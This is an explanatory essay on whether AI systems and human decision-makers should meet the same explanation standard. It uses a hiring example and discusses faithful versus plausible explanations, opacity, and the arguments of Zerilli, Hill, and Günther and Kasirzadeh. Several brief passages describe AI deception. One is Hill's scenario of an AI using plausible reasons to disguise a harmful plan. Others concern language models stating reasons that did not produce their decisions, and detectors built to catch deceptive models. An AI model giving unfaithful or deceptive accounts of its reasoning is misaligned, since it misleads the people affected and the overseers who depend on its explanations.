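# Explanation standards for AI systems and for human decision-makers

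## What is asked for when a decision must be explained

An explanation standard sets out what a decision-maker must be able to tell other people about how a decision was made. Such standards apply to judges, doctors, loan officers and hiring managers, and to the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that now do some of the same work. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether people and machines should meet the same standard. Some of the disagreement arises because they use "explanation", "opaque" and "standard" in different senses.

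Suppose a haulage company is hiring a depot supervisor. One applicant's CV shows six years of depot work, no experience of leading a team and an eighteen-month gap. A manager reads it, feels uneasy about the gap and rejects her. When she asks why, he says the job calls for someone who has led a team. Now suppose the company had instead used a model trained on its past hiring decisions. The model scores the same CV at 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the company's cut-off of 0.50, and the applicant receives a rejection with an automatic note: "insufficient team leadership". Without the gap, the manager would have invited her to an interview and the model would have scored her CV at 0.55.

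### Explanation and justification

An explanation is an account of what produced a decision. In both versions of the story, the gap produced it. A justification is an account of why a decision was right or permissible, whatever produced it. The company might justify the rejection by pointing out that the supervisor leads twelve people and that the applicant has never led anyone. That could be a good justification even though her lack of leadership experience was not the deciding factor.

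Philosophers of action make a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone in fact acts. The two can differ, as in its example of a government that has a good reason to tax sugary drinks, since the tax will reduce child obesity, but taxes them because some ministers own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. An action can also be explained without being justified. If the manager had rejected the applicant because he falsely believed she lost her last job for theft, his belief would explain the rejection, but nothing would justify it.

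An applicant who asks why a decision was made usually wants to know more than what caused it. Müller (2025) argues in *Deep opacity and AI* that people who ask this want a justification in terms of reasons, and that worries about opaque machines come from the human practice of giving such reasons. Zerilli writes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explainable AI treats explanations as a way for the people concerned to judge whether a decision was justified.

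An explanation does not always show whether a decision was made on acceptable grounds. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call a rule "nonintuitive" when people can read it but cannot make sense of why it should hold. Suppose the haulage company found that its model marks down everyone who lists an even number of former employers, and that its records bear the pattern out. The company would know what caused some of its rejections but not whether that was an acceptable reason for them. For such cases, Selbst and Barocas recommend records of how people built the model, including the options they considered and dropped.

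### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the decision. The manager's answer and the automatic note are both post hoc rationalisations, plausible reasons that were composed after the decision and played no part in it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either one without the other. One of the paper's examples is a system in which a separate component, trained on explanations written by people, writes the explanations. Its text will sound right, but nothing ensures that it reflects how the decision was made. When legal consequences depend on an explanation, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case, because the reader takes it for the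 real reason. The rejected applicant might spend two years learning to lead a team, apply again and be rejected again because of the gap.

An explanation can also be faithful but useless. The company could print every number that the model computed on the way to 0.20. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, note that any program on a deterministic computer permits an "explanation" of this sort, but that no one could understand it for any but trivial problems. They also point out that, of the infinitely many explanations that fit a single decision, only one matches the process behind it. That one is hard to identify because researchers cannot read a model's reasoning off its output. They instead test faithfulness through indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can yield different conclusions across tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding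 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

Explanations also differ in scope. The applicant wants to know what happened to her CV, and Zerilli remarks that she needs an account of that decision to challenge it. A trade union or a regulator may care more about whom the system generally rejects. A popular tool called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains single decisions. It alters details of one CV, records how the score changes, and fits a simple weighted sum that imitates the model for similar CVs. It then gives a short list of the factors that mattered most. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, reports the standard criticism of such tools, that the original model never used the weighted sum, so the list is inferred from outside the model and can be wrong.

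An account of the whole system would have to cover CVs not yet submitted. From it, the union could learn how short a gap has to be before the result changes, or what distinguishes the people the model passes from those it fails. Sheh and Monteath also ask how the training data gave rise to the rule, a question they found largely missing from the research of 2018. The manager can likewise give his reason for turning down this applicant, or describe how he picks supervisors and where he learned to distrust gaps.

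### How a model produces a score or a text

A neural network, the kind of model at issue in most of these disputes, is a long series of small sums arranged in layers. Software first turns the CV into a list of numbers, such as years of experience and months of gap. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive or zero if it is not (max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)). Further "hidden" layers do the same with the previous layer's results. The last layer yields one number, s, which the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts to a number between 0 and 1; the applicant's 0.20 corresponds to an s of about −1.39. The weights are set by a training program, not chosen by a programmer. The program runs past applications through the network, compares each score with what the company decided at the time, and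 shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, many thousands of times over. If the company's managers used to mark people down for gaps, the network will tend to do so too. Müller makes the general point that a bias in the data reappears in the program.

Suppose the company gives a language model the CV and asks for an assessment. The model is a network that computes a score z for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software converts these scores into probabilities, with token i getting e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. It then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until the assessment is complete. If the company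 then asks for the reason, the model generates it in the same way, and nothing in this procedure guarantees that the stated reason is what determined the assessment.

### Three sources of opacity

A decision-maker is opaque to an observer who cannot know or cannot understand how it works. Müller calls opacity "shallow" when an applicant does not know but the company making the decision could find out, "standard" when the experts do not know either, and "deep" when even the experts' best efforts could not remove it.

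The simplest source of opacity is secrecy. A company may decline to reveal how it selects people, whether a manager or a model does the selecting. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) describes the two usual excuses, that the method is a trade secret and that job candidates and others would "game the system" if they knew it. Selbst and Barocas accept that firms sometimes have valid grounds for withholding details, but they don't see the problem as specific to machines. People find ways to manipulate any fixed procedure, including a manager's known preferences.

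Complexity remains after the secrets are out. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that they "defy practical inspection and resist comprehension". They trace this to four mathematical properties, and each has a counterpart in the hiring model:

- *Linearity.* If every extra year of experience adds 0.03 to the score, anyone can extrapolate. If the effect of a year depends on how many came before, this is harder.
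- *Monotonicity.* The score might rise with experience up to ten years and fall afterwards, so that more is no longer always better.
- *Continuity.* A gap of eleven months might cost almost nothing and a gap of twelve months a great deal.
- *Dimensionality.* A model with 300 variables has 44,850 pairs of variables that might interact, before anyone considers triples.

Selbst and Barocas propose testing whether a person can work out in their head what the model would return for a given CV. They regard this as a minimum for understanding, since someone could pass without knowing why the model behaves as it does. A manager's impressions of a CV may be just as complicated as the model, but no one can inspect them directly.

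The remaining source is a mismatch of concepts. A network may respond to features of a CV that no human word describes, and then even a patient analyst with full access cannot explain them in ordinary language. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) give the example of the program AlphaGo, whose 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol surprised expert players. They suggest the move may have rested on a pattern that people had not thought of and have yet to understand. They also describe how researchers extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters, so the mismatch need not be permanent.

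It is uncertain how common such alien features are. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, and finds only very weak evidence that single units in a network represent the human ones. Selbst and Barocas worried less about the problem in 2018 because experts had chosen the input features of most credit models by hand, such as "length of employment". That reason does not apply to a network whose input is the raw text of a CV.

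### Deterministic, predictable, consistent, reliable

A decision-maker is deterministic if it always gives the same output for exactly the same input and internal state, and stochastic if its outputs vary by chance for the same input. Predictability is how well an observer can tell in advance what it will do. A consistent decision-maker treats cases alike when they are alike in every respect that matters. Reliability is how often it is right across the cases it handles. The hiring network is in principle deterministic when its weights are fixed. No one can test whether the manager is deterministic, because no one can put him in exactly the same state of mind twice to read the same CV.

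A procedure can have one of these properties without the others. A hash function, for example, is a fixed procedure that turns any file into a string of digits. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a quite different one, and for a well-designed function nobody knows a way to predict the string without running it. If the company rejected every CV whose string ended in an odd digit, its procedure would be fully deterministic. It would also be unpredictable to the applicant, inconsistent (two CVs that differ by a comma could get opposite decisions), and no more reliable than a coin toss.

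A trained network is much less erratic than a hash function, but its results can also be hard to foresee even though each step is fixed. Peters describes black-box systems as "mathematical glass boxes", made up entirely of computable steps that interact in ways too complex for people to trace.

Suppose the company now rolls a die for each applicant and invites those who get a six. This procedure is stochastic, so nobody can predict the result for any one CV, but the overall number of invitations is predictable. Out of 600 applications, about 100 will lead to an invitation, and in roughly 95% of rounds the number will be between 82 and 118.

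Reliability does not follow from any of the other properties. If 60 of the 600 applicants are suitable, a company that rejects everyone is deterministic, consistent and perfectly predictable. It is also right in 540 cases, or 90 per cent, but it never fills the post.

### Three meanings of "standard"

Some explanation standards are legal requirements. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, obliges organisations to disclose that an automated decision-making tool exists, as Selbst and Barocas note. It also foresees a "right to explanation", although according to Müller its extent and enforceability are disputed. In the United States, federal credit laws require lenders to give "adverse action notices" to people they turn down. Whether a rejected applicant has a legal claim to an explanation therefore depends on where she lives, what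 kind of decision it was and whether a person or a program made it.

A standard can also be what people expect. Most applicants would accept a sentence or two of reasons from a manager; Peters observes that people generally find such simplified accounts sufficient when the decision-maker is human. Expectations also rise with the stakes. Müller contrasts the very high, codified demands on legal and safety-critical decisions with the relaxed demands in other settings.

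The word can also mean what decision-makers deliver. The manager and the model in the example both delivered a plausible reason that was not the real one. Organisations know that human judgement is partly hidden, and they take steps to counter this. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a study of views on how people might contest algorithmic decisions, lists written criteria, training about unconscious bias, and decisions by panels as such steps. An organisation can thus deliver something better than any one manager could alone.

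A fair comparison of explanation standards uses the same sense of "standard" for AI systems and people. Comparing the legal duties on a hiring model with the casual answers that managers give in practice does not show that anyone demands more of the model, because it compares a requirement with a performance. The law might require the same of both, applicants might expect more from the model, and both might explain very little in practice.

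Asking different things of two decision-makers is a double standard when no relevant difference between them justifies it. The haulage company would be applying a double standard if it required written reasons from the manager of its northern depot but not from the manager of its southern depot, when both did the same job under the same conditions. Some authors use the phrase for any difference in demands, justified or not. A demand made of people and machines for the same reason is not a double standard in either sense. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) gives one such reason: an opaque procedure can threaten the autonomy of the people it affects, whether a human or an AI system carries it out.

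The dispute is over which differences between a manager and a model are relevant. According to the double standard argument, opaque AI need not be more transparent than people, because people accept human decision-makers who are just as opaque. Peters, who calls this the "equal opacity argument", replies that people who state a reason often then hold themselves to it, while AI explanation systems do not.

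## The proposal to hold people and machines to one standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) make an influential version of the double standard argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They suspect that people overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are, and so ask too much of machines. They support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and object only to some ideas about what that explanation should contain.

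### The demand for technical transparency

Their main target is a 2018 report by the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence of the House of Lords, the upper house of the UK Parliament. The committee conceded that "full technical transparency" was difficult or impossible for some systems and unhelpful in many cases. But it thought such transparency imperative in certain safety-critical fields, and wanted regulators to have the power to require more transparent AI there, even if it was less accurate. It also held that nobody should deploy a system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless the system could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. This might mean delaying the deployment of deep neural networks.

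Suppose a bank has a neural network that misjudges 5 borrowers in 100 and a simpler model, with rules anyone can read, that misjudges 8. A regulator with the powers the committee wanted could insist on the simpler model. But the bank could instead let a loan officer decide based on her impression of the applicant, and the regulator would not ask how she formed it. Zerilli and colleagues think this double standard keeps deep learning out of the fields that would benefit most from it.

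The committee's two demands differ, though. An explanation can satisfy a borrower without being technical, so a supporter of Zerilli and colleagues could accept the demand for a satisfactory explanation and reject the one for technical transparency.

### Dennett's three stances

The argument for equal treatment relies on three ways of explaining and predicting behaviour described by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone taking the physical stance uses physics and chemistry. Someone taking the design stance ignores the physics and asks how a thing's parts work together, or what it is built to do. Small children can use a video recorder this way, because they know what each button is for. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent and predicts what it will do from its beliefs and desires.

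Zerilli and colleagues give the example of Mary, who stays at home on a Saturday night because she had an expensive week and wants to save for a home. This intentional-level explanation refers only to what she believes and wants. A full account at the lower levels would list the states of billions of neurons, which wouldn't help a friend understand why she isn't coming out.

Zerilli and colleagues argue that official decisions have the same form as Mary's. A council deciding whether to fluoridate the water supply, or a judge passing sentence, has more beliefs to take into account and may have a legal duty to give reasons, but those reasons still consist of beliefs and aims. Nobody has ever required a design-level explanation from an official. AI tools now do some of the same work, and Zerilli and colleagues conclude that the same kind of explanation should be enough for these tools.

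This argument moves rather quickly from what people accept to what is enough. A rejected job applicant may settle for two sentences from a manager because she cannot get anything better. Zerilli and colleagues reply that extra detail can make an explanation worse. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they expect to hear the significant causes, not all of them. That is a good reason not to hand the applicant a printout of a network's weights, but an expert could still examine the weights on her behalf. European guidance on the GDPR, which Zerilli and colleagues cite as an example of the demands they question, recommended a mathematical explanation for that purpose.

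It is also unclear what a machine's "reasons" would be. Zerilli and colleagues say that anyone can take the intentional stance towards a system whose internal states represent things and change according to formal rules. They take no position on whether beliefs are real, even in people. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* agrees that full transparency is too much to ask, since reports on job applications never describe the committee members' neurons. But it doubts that we can demand intentional-level explanations instead, because many people deny that current algorithms have an intentional level.

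### Four ways to explain an insurance quote

Zerilli and colleagues illustrate what a machine's reasons might look like with four styles of explanation from Binns and colleagues, who drew them in 2018 from research on interpretable models and legal commentary on the GDPR. In their example, an insurer uses a model to predict a driver's chance of an accident and does not offer her its cheapest tier.

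| Style | What the driver learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | How much each factor raised or lowered her predicted risk | Her age and experience lowered it a lot, and keeping to speed limits lowered it a little. Night trips raised it, and her monthly mileage raised it slightly. |
| Sensitivity | What would have changed the result | She would have qualified if 10% or less of her driving had been at night, or if she had averaged 700 miles a month or less. |
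| Case-based | What happened with a similar customer | Claire, aged 38, drove 850 miles a month and made a quarter of her trips at night. She had an accident the following year. |
| Demographic | How people who share a characteristic fared | 26% of drivers who regularly travel at night qualified for the cheapest tier, as did 31% of drivers aged 30 to 39. |

Zerilli and colleagues think the input-influence and sensitivity styles come closest to the reasons people give. They compare a list of influences to a judge's reasons for findings of fact. The other two styles are weaker as explanations. The driver cannot tell from the 26% figure whether her night driving counted against her. Claire's accident may suggest that the price is fair, which would help to justify it, but the accident does not show what produced the price.

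A slightly earlier comparison of people and machines started from the law. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, examined when American law requires people to explain their decisions. They found little consistency about when it does, but a good deal about what an explanation has to contain. It should answer at least one of these questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
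- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

The input-influence style answers the question about main factors, and the sensitivity style answers the question about changes. The comparison with Claire would help with the remaining question only if the insurer also said which of her characteristics mattered.

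Doshi-Velez and colleagues judged that AI systems could generally provide explanations of this kind, though doing so would sometimes be a considerable burden. They recommended holding AI to a similar standard as people "for the present", and left open the possibility of a different standard later. *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (2021) also concludes that human and AI explanations are more alike than they appear. It suggests that lawyers tend to accept human explanations and reject AI ones, partly because the human ones seem to offer a certainty that they do not have.

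### When Zerilli and colleagues would ask for more

Zerilli and colleagues want the standard of explanation to rise with the stakes of the decision. For a web search ranking, it may be enough to certify the system before anyone buys it, much as an employer checks a qualification. For parole or medical screening, they also want regular independent reviews of how well the decision-maker performs, whether it is a person or a machine.

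They also allow an exception if AI becomes much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Regulators would then probably be right to hold it to a stricter standard, since apart from efficiency there is little reason to use a tool that is no better than a person. They do not extend this exception to explanations, because as far as they knew nobody had argued that machines could be more transparent than people. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue this in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, on the grounds that engineers can often specify how an algorithm works much more clearly than anyone can specify how a brain works.

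Zerilli and colleagues also consider and reject three reasons for holding machines to a higher standard. One is scale, since a single algorithm can decide about millions of people. They answer that a supreme court can too, and that a bigger impact only means higher stakes, which raise the standard for humans and machines alike. This answer is consistent with a single standard, but it may change little in practice. If the haulage company's model screens 40,000 CVs a year while each depot manager reads 60, a standard that depends only on the stakes would still be higher for the model.

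Another reason is accountability, because nobody can fine, disgrace or imprison an algorithm. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need such penalties only because their motives can lead them to act badly. Machines have no motives of that kind, so on this view penalties bring people up to the standard of machines. But the company that builds or buys the machine does have motives, and it may save money by using a carelessly made model. Doshi-Velez and colleagues count the possibility that a decision-maker could benefit itself at other people's expense among the grounds for demanding an explanation.

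The last reason is that important human decisions often go through committees and appeals, where people have to defend their views. Zerilli and colleagues cite research in which pretrial publicity swayed both judges and juries. They also describe a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which people in a photocopier queue were more willing to let someone go first if she gave a reason, even the empty reason that she had to make copies. They admit that a queue is not a public committee, and add that it is unfair to compare one machine with a group of people. But that depends on the choice at hand. If a parole board is considering replacing a panel of three with a program, the panel is the right comparison.

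### Hill's objection: people and machines hide different things

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates the argument with two premises:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

Hill objects to the step from equal transparency to equal demands, not to the claim of equal transparency itself. Two decision-makers may be equally transparent and still differ in what remains hidden. His most extreme example is the fear, which he associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that an AI might carry out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips. People's thinking is opaque too, but nothing in it would lead them to do that. If an AI did have such a plan, its ability to offer plausible reasons would only help to disguise it.

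Hill's more ordinary example is discrimination. Zerilli and colleagues had argued that bias in machines does not justify a higher standard, because people are biased too. Hill replies that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, while AI may find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. The haulage company knows that some managers distrust gaps in a CV, and it can warn them. A network might mark down applicants for some combination of postcode, typeface and job titles that is common in one ethnic group, and nobody would think to look for it.

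Hill claims that human opacity is more stable, uniform and safe than AI opacity. Human thinking evolved slowly and in similar environments, whereas developers build AI systems quickly, from different data and for different goals. He concludes that AI should meet a higher standard of transparency. He denies that this is a double standard, because he would ask the same of people if new kinds of people appeared as fast as new kinds of AI do and might care as little about human concerns.

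People are less uniform than this suggests. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the language model GPT-4o a judicial decision experiment that professional judges and students had already taken. Sympathy influenced the judges but not the students, who followed precedent. GPT-4o behaved like the students, and changing its instructions did not make it act like the judges. In this respect, the students were closer to GPT-4o than to the judges. Hill could answer that sympathy is a familiar influence and that his point is about how strange a decision can get, which one experiment with one model cannot settle.

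Even if Hill is right about the danger, explanations may not be the remedy. He says himself that plausible reasons would not help, and a long record of behaviour can show stability, uniformity and safety. Hill allows that there might be no relevant difference if there were only one kind of opaque AI, if it changed slowly, and if people had watched it for long enough to find it as predictable as a human being. He seems to be asking for evidence of safe behaviour, which testing can partly supply. Product liability law in the United States deals with some dangers without any explanation. As Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe it, a person injured by a badly designed product can recover damages whatever led the manufacturer to choose that design. Science also relies on results that nobody can fully explain or guarantee. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, suggests that requiring full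 transparency before trusting AI in science may be too demanding.

But tests can miss rare bizarre decisions. Suppose the company runs 3,000 CVs through its model and finds no bizarre decisions. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, there would still be about a 5% chance of this result, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. At that rate, a model that handles a million CVs a year would make about 1,000 bizarre decisions. The calculation assumes that the test CVs resemble the real ones and that the model does not change afterwards.

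An explanation can show testers what to test. Zerilli describes a model that researchers had trained to tell wolves from huskies. The explanation tool LIME showed that the model was relying on snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow. Tests on more photographs of the same sort might never have exposed this. Once the researchers knew, they could test the model on a wolf standing on grass. So Hill's objection supports more testing in general, and more explanation where the dangerous cases are too rare or too unexpected for testers to find. Only faithful explanations help in those cases, and their readers will mostly be experts, not the people the decisions affect.

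### Proper black boxes

Günther and Kasirzadeh make a different objection, that some systems cannot be explained at the intentional level at all. They start from a condition Dennett put on his own theory, that an observer can explain a system by its beliefs only if attributing those beliefs makes its behaviour reliably predictable. They also argue from design failures such as the Boeing 737 Max crash.

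Their example is a neural network that recognises dogs in pictures. It has 1,200 inputs, x₁ to x₁₂₀₀, each of which stands for the colour of a pixel. The network combines these into more abstract features, and one that decides whether there is a dog might be:

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

The formula is a caricature, because real networks mostly use weighted sums, but their features can be just as hard to put into words. Nobody can say what the network "believes" when this number is high. If people cannot state the content of a belief, they cannot attribute it to the network or predict anything from it. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a system a "proper" black box and hold that it can be explained only at the design level.

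The insurance styles of explanation do not help here. A sensitivity explanation might be that the network would have found a dog if pixel x₂ had been blue. This could be true of one picture and false of the next, so it does not make the network predictable. An explanation tool might offer an approximate reason in ordinary words, but nobody could check it, because nobody knows what the underlying feature means. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept Zerilli and colleagues' argument when it is applied to more transparent systems, such as logic-based chess computers. For true black boxes, they see no choice at present but to set a higher standard than people have to meet, which they call a double standard.

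Someone who defends equal treatment could point out that the dog network is usually right, so anyone who sees a dog in the picture can predict that the network will find one. Nobody can predict its mistakes, though, and those are the decisions people most want explained. The defender could also say that a person who recognises a dog at a glance is in much the same position. She cannot list the features her visual system used, and if she mentions the ears, she may be wrong.

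A design-level explanation of a proper black box would consist of formulas like the one above. An engineer might learn something from them, but a rejected applicant would not. Asking for a different kind of explanation achieves little if none would be useful to her. The company would then have to choose between a system it cannot explain to her and another system, which was the choice the House of Lords committee had in mind.

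Günther and Kasirzadeh mention another possible reason for different demands in a footnote, but do not develop it. People, unlike machines, have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive forms of transparency. This would matter even if brains were easy to read. Zerilli imagines a council that scans its members' brains before they vote on a building height limit, and he objects that the scans would be useless, but many members would object even if the scans were useful.

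Privacy explains the limit on what anyone may ask of people, but it does not show that anyone needs to know more about machines. It also does not protect everything a manager does at work, since an employer can ask for his interview notes without prying into his mind. Inspecting a machine can also intrude on earlier applicants' privacy if its training data includes their CVs.

### Zerilli's later position

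Zerilli returned to the subject as sole author in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*. A journal accepted the paper in 2020, before Günther and Kasirzadeh published theirs, and it does not discuss Hill, but it contains material for a reply. Zerilli still holds that a machine that fills a human office should meet the standards for a person in that office, unless there is a special reason not to. He now adds an independent test, under which an explanation is usually good enough to assess a decision if it is brief and lets people predict the system's behavior at least as well as people's explanations let others predict their behavior.

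On this test an explanation can describe a system's inner workings in "highly idealized" terms, as long as it tracks the system's behaviour. Zerilli could therefore reply to Günther and Kasirzadeh that an approximate explanation need not capture a network's abstract features, provided that it predicts the results. He also accepts explanations that do not mention beliefs at all, if they are brief and predictive, which makes it less important whether anyone can say what a network "believes".

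Zerilli's test can expose a post hoc rationalisation even though he does not insist on faithfulness. The haulage company's automatic note gave "insufficient team leadership" as the reason for rejecting the applicant, which implies that she would get an interview if she had led a team. If the company changes only that line of her CV and the model still rejects her, the note fails the test. If the company removes the gap and the score rises to 0.55, an explanation that mentions the gap passes. The test can also accept a misleading explanation. Zerilli discusses a risk model that uses criminal history and age, but not race. If an explanation cited race and still predicted the scores, he would call it somewhat misleading but valuable, because race is correlated with the factors that the model does use.

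Zerilli also says that design-level detail may be required when an intentional-level explanation does not reliably predict a system's behavior, when the system malfunctions, or when nobody can make sense of a correlation it has found. The first condition covers the dog network if no short account predicts its results. This brings Zerilli's position close to that of Günther and Kasirzadeh. They would still disagree about how often such systems occur, and answering that question requires studying particular networks.

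Zerilli and six co-authors make the same general complaint in a later book, *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence*. As quoted in the Physics World review *friend or foe machine learning and how it is shaping our lives*, they object that people demand exceptionally high transparency from AI in fields where human decision-makers cannot provide it.

### When the machine can state its own reasons

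Zerilli and colleagues were writing about systems that output a score or a label. As late as 2021, *Truthful AI* reported that explanations usually came from external tools or from the people overseeing a system. If the haulage company uses a language model, it can ask the model why it rejected the applicant and get a written reply. The reasons in that reply may have played no part in the decision, but because the model appears to explain its decision as the manager does, the claim that AI is as transparent as people seems easier to defend.

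The argument from proper black boxes also changes. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that the beliefs researchers attribute to highly capable models predict those models' behaviour well, which was not generally true of early models. By Dennett's test, people may treat such a model as having beliefs even if nobody can interpret its internal features. The same paper warns against assuming that language models form beliefs or respond to evidence as people do. This supports Hill, because a model may give a reason that sounds familiar but comes from a process unlike human reasoning.

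*AI and World Models* (2026) objects to this way of talking, maintaining that language models have no beliefs and that it is dangerous to assume they do. A follower of Dennett would answer that all that matters is whether attributing beliefs to a model predicts its behaviour. But that can be difficult to determine too. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), the context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and models readily treat the description of a situation as a cue to play a role. If the company's instructions describe the ideal supervisor as "steady", the model might treat the gap as a sign of unreliability, but it might ignore the gap if the wording were different.

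Zerilli's later defence assumes that people can take the good faith of AI systems for granted. He wrote that the systems he had in mind, networks trained for narrow tasks such as scoring prisoners for parole, were too simple to have deceptive motives. Researchers now consider deception by language models a serious enough risk to build detectors for it, so the company should not assume good faith when the model explains itself.

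The company can still apply his predictive test. Suppose the model's stated reason for rejecting the applicant is that she has never led a team. The company can add a year of team leadership to one copy of her CV, remove the gap from another, and run each version many times under the same instructions. If only removing the gap changes the result, the stated reason fails the test. The company cannot rerun the manager's decision in this way.

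## The argument that human thinking is itself computation

Another argument for equal treatment starts from what human thinking is. The double standard argument compares how much anyone can find out about human and machine decisions, whereas this one compares the processes that produce them:

1. Computation in the brain produces human decisions.
2. Computation produces the decisions of AI systems.
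3. Like cases deserve like standards.
4. So people and AI systems owe the same explanation.

Nobody disputes step 2, since the haulage company's hiring model is a long series of sums. Philosophers have argued about step 1 for more than seventy years. Step 3 helps the argument only if the fact that people and the model both compute is a similarity that matters when someone asks for an explanation.

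### What it means to say that the brain computes

Computing here means following a finite set of mechanical rules step by step. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a very simple machine that does this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, a Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a scanner that reads the symbol in one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A table determines, for each combination of symbol and state, whether the scanner writes, erases or moves one cell along, and which state comes next. Turing argued that such a machine could carry out any symbolic procedure that a person can carry out by rote, and almost everyone since has agreed.

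According to the computational theory of mind, reasoning and deciding are literally computations that run on nerve cells instead of silicon. Its supporters allow for many processes running at once, and for rules that fix only the probability of the next state. They don't claim that the brain contains a tape, as a Turing machine does, or that anyone could program it like a laptop.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) made a cautious case for thinking machines and admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments. He compared the mind to an onion, though he did not regard this as proof. Whenever researchers explain some function of the brain mechanically, people say it was only a skin around the real mind. If researchers keep stripping off skins and find nothing inside the last one, the whole mind is mechanical.

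Turing argued more firmly that a digital computer with enough speed and storage can mimic any machine that moves between distinct states. He accepted that the nervous system is not such a machine, because a slight difference in one nerve impulse can have a large effect. But he thought a computer could still give the right sort of answer. Suppose someone asks a continuous calculating device for the value of π. The computer cannot predict the device's exact reply, but it can pick from 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would find it very hard to tell the two apart. Because different processes produce the answers, a faithful explanation of one answer could be false of the other, even if the answers match. Likewise, a machine that decides just as a manager does might still need a different explanation.

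In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam made a stronger claim, that mental states are the states of a probabilistic automaton, which is like a Turing machine except that chance plays a part in each move. On this view, called machine functionalism, a state is a belief or a fear because of how it interacts with the senses, behaviour and other mental states, so a creature made of silicon could be in the same mental states as a person. The manager's unease would be whatever state tends to arise in him when he sees a gap in a CV and tends to make him reject the applicant.

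Ned Block and Jerry Fodor objected in 1972 that an automaton has only finitely many states, while a person can form endlessly many new thoughts. Also, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John, and unstructured states do not explain why. Fodor proposed instead that the brain manipulates sentences in an inner language, whose words combine in different orders.

Fodor's main argument that thinking is computation starts from the fact that reasoning often leads people from true beliefs to other true beliefs. Logicians have shown that rules based only on the shapes of symbols can likewise lead from true sentences to other true sentences. From "every supervisor must have led a team" and "she has not led a team", a program can derive "she cannot be supervisor" without understanding what a team is. Engineers have built machines that follow such rules. If the brain is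 also such a machine, that would explain how a physical organ can reason.

This is an inference to the best available explanation, so its strength depends on the alternatives. Fodor called his theory "the only game in town" in 1975, but in the 1980s many researchers came to prefer neural networks as models of the mind. Most of them still thought the mind computes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no well-confirmed theory of how nerve cells would carry out Turing-style computation. Fodor himself doubted that such computation could account for all thinking. To find the best explanation of some evidence, as judges and doctors often do, a person has to decide what is relevant and which account is simplest overall, and Fodor thought rules sensitive only to the parts of a symbol would miss both.

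### Marr's levels and the cash register

Even if the brain computes, it is unclear what "the same explanation" would be. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) used the example of a supermarket cash register to argue that fully understanding an information-processing device means understanding it at three levels.

An explanation at the level Marr called computational theory states what the cash register does and why. It adds up prices, and Marr explained why it adds rather than multiplies them by listing rules that shoppers take for granted. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Mathematicians can prove that these conditions define addition.

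The level of representation and algorithm concerns how the cash register adds. The register might use decimal numerals, start with the rightmost digits and carry when a sum exceeds 9. If it used Roman numerals, it would need another method. The hardware level concerns the wires and transistors. A child adding on paper may use the same algorithm as the register with quite different hardware.

The same questions can be put to the haulage company's two ways of hiring:

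| Level | Cash register | Hiring model | Depot manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does, and why | Adds prices, because that is what a fair bill requires | Predicts whom the company would have invited in the past | Tries to pick someone who will run the depot well |
| How it does it | Decimal digits, with carrying | Weighted sums over the contents of a CV | Largely unknown |
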